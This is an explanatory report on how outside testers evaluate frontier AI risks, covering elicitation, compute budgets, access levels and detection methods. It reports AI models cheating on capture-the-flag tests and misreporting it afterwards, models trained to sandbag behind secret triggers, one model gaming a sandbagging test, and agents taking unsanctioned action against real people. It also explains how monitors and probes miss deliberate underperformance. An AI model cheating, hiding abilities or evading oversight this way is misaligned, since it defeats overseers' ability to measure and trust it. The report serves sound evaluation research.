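# What outside testers can and cannot verify about frontier AI risks

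## What it means for an outsider to verify an AI risk

Outside testers of frontier AI are people who assess the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that build them, without working for those companies. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI run their own safety tests and publish conclusions, but they have a commercial stake in the results, and much of the evidence stays inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear the consequences of systems they have little ability to scrutinise. Outside testers try to provide some of that scrutiny, and how much they can provide depends a good deal on the exact claim they are checking.

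Two of the main testers are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, designs and runs tests to give governments empirical evidence of what frontier systems can do. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own and reviews developers' arguments about risk. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. SecureBio tests biological capabilities and the safeguards around them, often before a model's release. A tester that works outside a developer is not necessarily independent of it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than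 100 signatories, calls for developers not to own or govern the organisations that assess them, and for no payment to depend on the findings.

The severe risks discussed here fall into four domains. Cyber-offence covers models that find and exploit flaws in computer systems. Biological weapons uplift is the extra help a model gives someone who wants to make or use such a weapon, beyond their other resources. Loss of control covers AI agents that act against the wishes of the people running them; METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes the question of whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm and get away with it. Automated AI research is the use of models to build better models, and the fear is that models could improve faster than anyone can test them.

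### Four claims about one model

Someone who calls a model dangerous or safe may be making any of four claims. A capability claim is about what the model can do with good tools and full effort. A propensity claim is about what it tends to do when it has a choice. A safeguard claim is that something (a refusal, a filter, a monitor, a limit on who gets access) will stop the harm. A risk claim is about how probable and how severe a harm is in the world outside the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses this definition of risk, which comes from an international safety standard. Testing cannot determine whether that level of risk is acceptable.

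Suppose a tester gives a model the source code of a flawed program, and the model returns an input meant to crash it. The tester runs the program on that input, and it crashes. This verifies that the model is capable of finding such an input, without relying on the developer's claims. The tester still does not know whether the model would look for flaws without being asked, or whether the public version would refuse the same request from an ordinary user.

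Even full answers on those points would not settle how large the risk is. The harm also depends on how many people want to attack, what they could already do with ordinary tools, whether important software contains flaws of the kind the model finds, and how fast the maintainers repair them. Because the maintainers can use the same model, one confirmed ability could lead to more successful attacks or to fewer, and the crash on the tester's screen doesn't show which. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that factors external to an AI system influence the risk, so tests of the system alone give only part of the answer. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole organisation's risk from one component.

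Real risk assessments separate these claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to capability, propensity and the state of the safeguards. The section on misalignment (models that pursue the wrong goals) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its overall level of risk on claims that an outsider could accept or reject separately: that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that safeguards would probably limit several kinds of catastrophe, and that the company has thought of the right threats.

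Developers connect capability claims to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. One example, from *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Thresholds are attractive because they let developers ask what a model can do instead of forecasting its effects on the world, but the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

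An early-warning threshold also depends on testers detecting a milder ability before the dangerous one appears. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object that nobody can guarantee this. The dangerous ability may emerge between scheduled tests, soon after the milder one, or a single improvement may bring both at once.

### Showing an ability and ruling one out

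One success proves that a model has a capability, provided the grader scored it correctly and the model had not simply memorised the answer. Failures prove much less, because the model might have succeeded on a better test. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity in which a low score greatly understated what a model could do. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

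Statistics can put a number on a run of failures, within limits. Let p be the model's true chance of success in each run, and let the runs be independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Discard as implausible every value of p that would make such a streak rarer than one in twenty. The largest value left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten runs produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A hundred runs without a success lower that limit to about 3%, and lowering it below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 such runs.

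Whether a 3% success rate is reassuring depends on who else can try and how often. At that rate, a person with a hundred attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Small samples are also weak evidence of reliability. One success in ten runs proves that the ability exists, but it shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 0.5%.

This arithmetic covers only one task under one set-up. It does not account for the possibility that the test was the wrong one, or that the model did not try. If the testers gave the model poor tools, a hundred runs will not show what it could do with better ones. Drawing out a model's full ability (elicitation) takes expertise, and a model that deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) would produce the same string of failures as a model that cannot do the task. The figure also does not carry over to other tasks. A model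 that answers 60% of the questions in a standard test set will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, as Barnett and Thiergart note, but an attacker's tasks do not come from a standard set.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of this asymmetry that harder questioning of the model cannot remove. If a model can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and perhaps finer ones, and knows how the evaluator perceives things, it can work out which inputs look alike to the evaluator and reply as though it saw no further. A model that confuses two inputs the evaluator can separate must give both the same reply, so enough probing exposes it. A pass therefore establishes a minimum for what the model can distinguish, but never a maximum, and no test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. Any argument from behaviour alone that a model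 lacks some ability has to assume that the model cooperates. The theorem is about drawing distinctions, which a task requires but which does not guarantee success at the task. It establishes that concealment is possible but leaves open whether any existing model conceals anything.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not show that a dangerous capability exists, so it would be a mistake to read the paper as proof of hidden dangers.

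Some claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability are still safe to accept. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, accepts such claims when the model falls far short of the capability in question. GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum also treats it as evidence of acceptable risk if a new model scores consistently below one that experts already consider safe. Neither argument works at the frontier, where models are closer to dangerous capabilities and there is no stronger model with a safe record to compare them with.

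Testers can also assess the risk of misuse by people without finding the full extent of a model's capabilities, provided they draw out more than any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, for instance where testers can train the model further and attackers cannot, but they doubt that current tests meet this condition, and it fails if someone steals the model. This approach does not cover a misaligned model acting on its own, which could use capabilities that neither testers nor attackers had drawn out.

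The same asymmetry applies to propensities and safeguards. One harmful act in a realistic test proves that a model will sometimes act that way, and one successful bypass proves that a safeguard can fail. But finding no harmful acts or bypasses doesn't prove that the model will always behave well or that the safeguard will hold. Outsiders can therefore confirm danger more firmly than safety, which is awkward because developers most want them to confirm reassuring claims.

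### Five questions for every domain

How much an outsider can establish about a particular claim comes down to five questions.

1. Is the claim well defined? "The model found this flaw in this program" is. "The risk is low" is not, until someone attaches a scenario and a level to it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds developers' current claims about loss of control too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

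2. Is there a ground truth to score against? In a "capture the flag" exercise a model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system, and a program can check the answer. Open-ended answers about biology need a marking scheme from experts, and then someone has to check the markers. For a model's intentions there is no answer sheet.

3. Can anyone test it safely? Nobody can ethically find out whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Testers use stand-ins, such as the multiple-choice questions that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives as an example, and must then argue that the stand-in tracks the real thing.

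4. Can an outsider reach the evidence? A model's answers are easy to collect. Whether a company's monitors cover all of its internal use is a fact about the company, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on such controls as on the model. The level of access decides what a tester can check.

5. Does the result survive a model that recognises the test? A model that behaves well because it has spotted the examiner gives no evidence about its conduct elsewhere. Anthropic's report lists among its own limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

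### Verification by the tester and by the public

A tester who has read a company's internal logs may have verified a claim, but members of the public who read the tester's report can rely only on the tester's word and whatever evidence the report contains.

Outside testers verify to very different depths. In a report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which an outsider repeats or reviews the developer's work, from robustness testing, in which the outsider uses their own methods. A review can be shallower still. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not independently check the underlying facts. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to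 make such differences visible, though they consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer.

Researchers disagree about how much the public should have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues take financial auditing as their model, in which experts see confidential records and everyone else relies on the published opinion. They argue that many details about AI systems are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this model is premature for loss of control, because auditors need settled standards and none exist yet for that risk. She wants testers to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the testers were not lying, but they could form their own view of the hard judgment calls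 and tell whether the testers had investigated thoroughly or gone easy on the developer. With a similar aim, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covering what developers tested, how, and what they did with the results.

The audit model seems better suited to claims with a definite answer, such as whether a company ran a test it promised. When the conclusion is a judgment, readers can learn from an expert's signature who made it, but little about whether it was sound. Publication also has gaps. In METR's pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, each company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. All four stayed, but if one had left, readers would not have learned of it from the company or the terms of the exercise.

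## Whether a test brings out what the model can do

A test score depends on the model and on what the tester gave it to work with. A tester who does too little elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, will report the model as weaker than it is. A score can also be too high because the model cheated, or too low because it held back on purpose.

### The parts of elicitation

A language model only produces text. To attack a practice network or repair a program, it needs agent software, which testers call a scaffold or harness, that runs the commands the model writes, shows it the results and lets it continue. Without that software, the model has to get everything right without seeing the results of anything it tries. Better agent software produced GPT-4 Turbo's large gain on the vulnerability benchmark. On long tasks, the software also needs to have the model summarise its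 earlier work when the transcript becomes too long for it to take in at once. Otherwise the run ends there, even if it was going well.

A developer may know better than an outsider which scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, suits its model. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its own coding agent. Swapping one decent scaffold for another may matter much less than having one at all. When METR (2026) moved its software tests to new infrastructure and revised the tasks, it attributed most of the change in scores to the new tasks and random noise, and only a small share to the infrastructure.

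A prompt sets out the task, the allowed methods and when the model may stop. If a model misreads a vague prompt, it loses marks, and testers can't tell from the score alone whether it misread the prompt or lacked the skill. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions (METR, 2026).

The number of attempts matters because many real users, including attackers, can try again. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models resubmit answers on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Scores rose on all five, including by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). On that exam, resubmitting raised scores by 25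 points when models were told after each try whether they were right, and by 9 when they were not. The relevant figure depends on the threat, because someone attacking a computer finds out at once whether the attack worked, but someone relying on a model's answer to an open-ended scientific question may not.

Testers can also split a fixed budget into several separate runs and count a question as solved if any run solves it. Replacing one long run with ten short ones raised the average on the exam questions from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the newest models did slightly worse with the short runs.

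Further training means adjusting the model itself on examples of the task. A model may have the knowledge for a task but fail to apply it in the form the test requires, and a few worked examples can correct this. Testing without further training understates what someone could do with the model if they obtained its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and could train it freely. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that a single correct demonstration sometimes raised the scores of models that were not deliberately underperforming.

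Refusals are the last component. When a safeguard makes a model decline a dangerous request, the model scores zero whether or not it could have done the task. Developers therefore make "helpful-only" versions with reduced safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using one to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one. These versions provide good evidence of what a model can do, but poor evidence of what the ordinary version tends to do. In one test described in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the ordinary GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs and the helpful-only version in 93%.

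Thorough elicitation is risky because it means giving a capable model powerful tools and removing its restraints. AISI tests models' cyber abilities with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in a routine test of this kind took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Closing off the internet after such an incident makes the test safer but may lower the model's score.

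### Computing budgets

Outside testers have measured computing budget more carefully than the other components. They count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With a larger budget, a model can try more approaches and correct its mistakes. If the budget runs out halfway through a task, the model fails even if it could have finished with more tokens.

AISI and the security firm Irregular reran some of their private cyber tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks fell only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget T:

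success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(T)

so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI illustrates the stakes with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, and works out at a little over 5 points per doubling. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

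The same pattern appeared on longer tasks. "The Last Ones" is AISI's cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks) in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's systems. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the average number of steps it completed was still rising at that limit. AISI expected the average to keep rising with more tokens, so the test did not establish how far the model could get.

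Longer runs on the smaller tasks cost too little to explain why testers would stop early. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks, the number McFadyen and colleagues used, would cost roughly $3,500 per model. Costs rise when testers want long ranges, many models and enough repeats to estimate a rate precisely.

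Outside cybersecurity, the effect of extra budget varies widely. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests typically allow with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
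| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. The two software benchmarks already had generous budgets. HealthBench is unusual because scores barely improved with 600 times the usual budget. Medical answers may depend on knowledge that further thinking cannot supply, or the study's single scaffold may have been a poor fit for the task. McFadyen and colleagues leave both explanations open, so a flattened curve shows only the limit of one model in one set-up.

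With larger budgets, newer models also solved harder tasks than older ones did, and solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solution on some benchmarks but not on others. A small, fixed budget can therefore hide more of each successive model's ability and make progress look slower than it is.

AISI nonetheless keeps a low token limit for comparing scores over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks progress on a set of short cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens each, which AISI acknowledges understates what the models can do. Lifting the limit would push success rates so high that AISI could no longer calculate the trend.

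### Checkpoints

A model's name can cover several checkpoints, the versions its developer saves during training. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed a second range, "Cooling Tower". The later one completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The difference on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck, but completing "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, is harder to dismiss as luck. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what frontier models can do. McFadyen and colleagues report that the later checkpoint's average number of steps completed on "The Last Ones" leveled off before 100 million tokens, at a high number but short of the full range.

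Pre-release tests are especially prone to this problem because the developer may still be working on the model. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. In its later, more detailed assessment of Anthropic, METR called the version it had tested "Model 3 Early".

If a score is reported without the budget or the checkpoint, it shows only that some version of the model, with some amount of computing, did at least this well, and only if the grading was sound. It doesn't set an upper limit on what the released model can do. Readers also can't compare it with another model's score, since the whole difference might come from the budgets. AISI gives an example of a claim that states its conditions: with 2.5 million tokens per task, in AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take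 human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the test set. The wording is clumsy, but readers can see which conditions the result depends on.

### Scores that cheating inflates

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while cheating makes it look more capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the scope of the task or forbidden by its rules. For example, if a model looks up the solution to a hacking task online, a careless tester will record that it can break into the target, when it has only shown that it can search.

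In July 2026 AISI published a study of cheating in five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models worked on capture-the-flag tasks with limits on what they were allowed to hack, and nobody had prompted them to cheat. Another AI model read each run, including the reasoning and actions, and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that staff had identified by hand. Because the monitor can still miss attempts, AISI treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds.

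All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Chance alone could move each figure by two or three points either way, so the ranking of models with similar rates means little. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

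AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect real misunderstanding in some cases. The models' written reasoning was also unreliable evidence, because it often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

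These rates count attempts to cheat, which inflate a score only if they succeed and nobody notices. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheat among them, but reviewers can only catch cheats they recognise. AISI expects checking to get harder as models find less obvious methods. The reviews also slow down testers who are already short of time before a release.

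Cheating can make a test result unreliable, as it did when METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human one hour. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, so the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts. It was about 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and 71 hours if they were left out, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably.

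None of the three methods gives the true figure. Recording a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Recording the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Dropping the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR concluded that none of the numbers was a robust measurement, and instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

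### Sandbagging and the search for it

A model that sandbags underperforms deliberately, giving wrong answers that look like honest mistakes. A model that refuses declines openly, so the tester can count the refusals or switch to a helpful-only version. When the problem is weak elicitation, the model is trying, and its score rises when it gets better tools or more time, whereas better tools may not raise a sandbagging model's score.

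Taylor and colleagues describe several reasons a model might hide its abilities on a test. A model might reason that a high score would lead to restrictions, and underperform to avoid them. A developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge might only teach the model not to show it. Training that discourages open refusals might leave hidden ones, and a dishonest developer could train a model to fail on purpose.

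To detect sandbagging, a tester has to compare what the model did with what it could have done, which is usually what the test was meant to measure. *Propensities Please* (2026) addresses this by giving a model similar questions with and without a note warning that models scoring too high will lose some of their abilities. A lower score with the note suggests sandbagging, provided that the model made an honest effort without it.

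Another way to detect deliberate underperformance comes from psychologists who examine people suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. On a hundred such questions, guessing would produce a score of 17 or lower less than one time in twenty, so a very low score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in particular positions rather than avoid the correct one, and their scores did not fall below chance in the way the test looks for. Larger models might behave differently, but the result makes a poor score that isn't below chance weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

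The most thorough published test of detection methods is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran at AISI with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and a researcher from Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they did worse than they could, unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The organisers could use the trigger to prove that these models had the hidden ability. The other three were honest, though some had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A blue team then had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

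In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it described one of the actual sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

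Of the methods for detecting sandbagging, those that used only the models' outputs did worst, because a model that closely imitates a weaker one shows few signs of it in its outputs. Probes did better but also raised false alarms. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test itself restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it could not reliably identify them because some honest models improved too. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside testers often get.

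The final game had only five models and one blue team, too few to estimate a detection rate. Detection may also have been harder than in real life, because the red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it. In a commentary on the results, Taylor and Bloom argue that a real sandbagging model would probably have to reason about when and how to fail, and that a tester might be able to read that reasoning. In an earlier practice round, a model that made visibly intentional errors was easy to catch.

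When METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it had an AI system review the reasoning that the model wrote while working. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review helped METR decide that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and that it also found many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. METR had to take OpenAI's word for these answers, but they covered things that outside testing would not have revealed.

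By 2026, METR's pre-release work relied more on information from developers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire about capabilities and controls, an interview with a member of staff, and earlier trends. METR also ran its own tests over 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible, but used them as supporting evidence. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, also over 10 business days, and did not try to say whether the model had any particular alignment properties. OpenAI gave METR raw reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. METR's own tests were also becoming too easy to measure the full capabilities of the strongest models. The 38 hard tasks it gave Claude Mythos 5 were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on that model's capabilities, even leaving aside the possibility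 of sandbagging.

### Whether a low score can rule an ability out

Testers can use helpful-only versions of a model to deal with refusals, better tools to deal with weak elicitation, and more runs to deal with bad luck. These methods do not show whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability or is holding back, which is called sandbagging. This suggests that a test can rule out a capability only if the tester can first rule out sandbagging, and judging by the auditing game, testers who see only outputs cannot do that.

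A little probability makes the argument more precise. Let c be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let f be the chance that a model with the ability would fail the whole test anyway. Suppose that a model without it always fails. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

cf / (cf + 1 − c)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and a 10% chance that it would fail the test even if it did. A failure then lowers the chance that it has the ability to about 9%. If earlier models and the general trend had already made the ability 90% likely, the same failure lowers that chance only to 47%. The same test therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve, even if sandbagging, where a model deliberately holds back, stays just as rare. Repeating the test makes it less likely that a capable model fails through bad luck, but it doesn't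 reduce the risk from sandbagging, because a model that holds back can do so every time.

The best reply is that a tester needs only a small f, not proof that no sandbagging took place, and there are reasons to think f is small for current models. Holding back convincingly over a long task takes planning. In its 2025 work, METR found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that it had done so. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote down an intention to underperform on coding tasks and then produced correct code anyway. Models may also misjudge what a test is for. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests but was wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples.

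A tester who can train the model may also be able to remove sandbagging without detecting it, as training on a single demonstration did in the auditing game. This would lower f directly.

AISI's cheating study seems to count against the first part, since models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. But both findings can be true, because a forbidden shortcut may take one action and no deliberation, while keeping a score at a chosen level across a long test probably takes more deliberation. Models may come to need less written reasoning for this too, and reasoning traces are informative only if the developer has not trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of them. The second part also has gaps. Training on demonstrations works best where someone can write down a correct answer, which is difficult for open-ended research, and the models in the auditing game may have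 been easier to unlock than a model that sandbagged for its own reasons.

For present models, the reply seems to answer the argument well where testers can read the reasoning and the tasks are long, and much less well where they see only short answers. It also makes the outsider's conclusion depend on facts about training that only the developer has. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had not trained against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and that its monitoring had caught the model misbehaving fairly openly. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model had improved or had learned to hide its misbehaviour would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which pre-release testing has not traditionally included.

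## What outside testers may see and what they may publish

Outside testers work with whatever a developer chooses to give them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it, and time to do the work. A tester can have plenty of one and very little of the others. For example, someone who questions a model for months will not learn from it whether the developer's monitors cover every internal use, and someone given a complete set of internal documents will get little from them with only four days to read.

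### Access to the model

With black-box access, a tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Charnock and colleagues use the term broadly to include querying earlier checkpoints, using a helpful-only version, reading the model's raw written reasoning and switching off the filters around the model. By this definition, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would still count as black-box, even though it included a "railfree" version and raw reasoning.

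Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and lets the tester train the model further on chosen data. Suppose a model would pick a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in a thousand tries. A black-box tester would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, whereas a tester who can see the probabilities may be able to learn the rate from a single try. The probabilities help less on long tasks, because those for a single step don't show how likely a whole course of action is. For detecting sandbagging, the ability to train the model matters more. Training restored the hidden abilities in AISI's auditing game, and a black-box tester could not have used it.

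With white-box access, the tester can see and alter the model's inner workings, including its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and its gradients (which show how small internal changes would affect the output). The tester can also choose what further training should reward. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods can uncover dangerous capabilities that questioning misses. They expect white-box access to give the most accurate assessments but also consider it the riskiest for the developer.

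### Information and time

A tester might want four kinds of non-public information: what the training data contained, how the company deploys the model, how the company's own tests went, and what safeguards it uses. The company can share each kind in more or less detail. For example, it might answer questions about its own tests with only a yes or no, add its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or hand over full reports and transcripts. In 2025 OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Transcripts would have let METR check whether a low internal score came from a weak model or a weak test.

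The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but testers have often had far less. Apollo Research and AISI had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 a year later, half the Code's figure. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt their tools or repeat runs that went wrong.

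Giving testers more time can delay a release, and the company has to supervise them for longer. If the developer keeps working on the model during those 20 days, the testers may evaluate a different version from the one it releases.

### Three levels and the word "appropriate"

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Matching phrase in the EU Code |
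|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation | "more innovative" |

At AL1, testers can confirm that a model has an ability or that a filter fails in a particular case. They can say much less about which abilities the model lacks, because the results depend heavily on which prompts they tried. At AL2, testers can better estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities, since they can train the model and aim their tests at gaps that the company's documents expose. At AL3, they can also check many of the company's claims by reading its full test reports and working directly with its filters.

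The Code calls for the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Any of the three standards in the table counts as appropriate, but the Code doesn't spell out what each involves in practice. Charnock and colleagues matched the standards to access levels using their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. They put "best practice" at the lowest level, probably because good practice at the start of 2026 amounted to black-box access with little information. On this interpretation, a company could give testers only black-box access and still call it appropriate, although Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 only for minor updates and low-risk models.

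### Why developers hold back

Developers fear that deeper access will help someone steal or copy a model. Even the probabilities of output tokens can reveal details of its size and design. A tester who can train a model and probe its filters learns where the filters fail, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues add that people who evaluate several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Deeper access also takes staff time, since somebody has to set it up, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a release, when staff are busiest.

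Leaks from testers are a realistic concern. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. It also restricts what its own staff know. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

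Most of the proposed remedies come from other industries. A developer can keep the model's weights on its own servers and let testers work through an interface. It can record everything they do, give them accounts that expire, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Non-disclosure agreements add a legal penalty for leaks, and a single liaison can save staff time. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably handle both the security risk and the burden on staff, but acknowledge that some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow for very large computations.

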